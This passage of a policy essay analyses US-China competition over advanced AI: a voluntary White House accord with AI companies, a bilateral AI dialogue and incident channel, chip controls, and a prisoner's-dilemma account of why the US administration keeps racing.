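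Trump rejected the idea. The New York Times reported on 14 September that he had said the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. Katzke and Futerman call a public promise a relatively weak commitment, because whoever breaks it loses little more than credibility. The accord may make individual companies more careful, but it doesn't limit how fast they can go or assure China that they will slow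 down.

The agreement with China, announced on 25 September, bears more directly on a race between states. It set up a series of talks, with the next due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", leaving out Washington's term "super intelligence", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful if either began to take sabotage seriously. But it doesn't let either country check what the other is building.

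Events over the next two months gave each side little new reason to trust the other. In November, Washington tightened its chip controls again and Trump repeated that the winner would win everything. The Chinese party journal's warning about an intelligence explosion did not include a call to slow down.

The two governments may be playing different games. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". If he means it and believes that the winner takes everything, he is still in the original prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever China does. Better inspections wouldn't change his mind, because he would want to race even if he were certain that China had stopped. To give up the race, he would have to come to believe in the danger or expect China to sabotage an American project.
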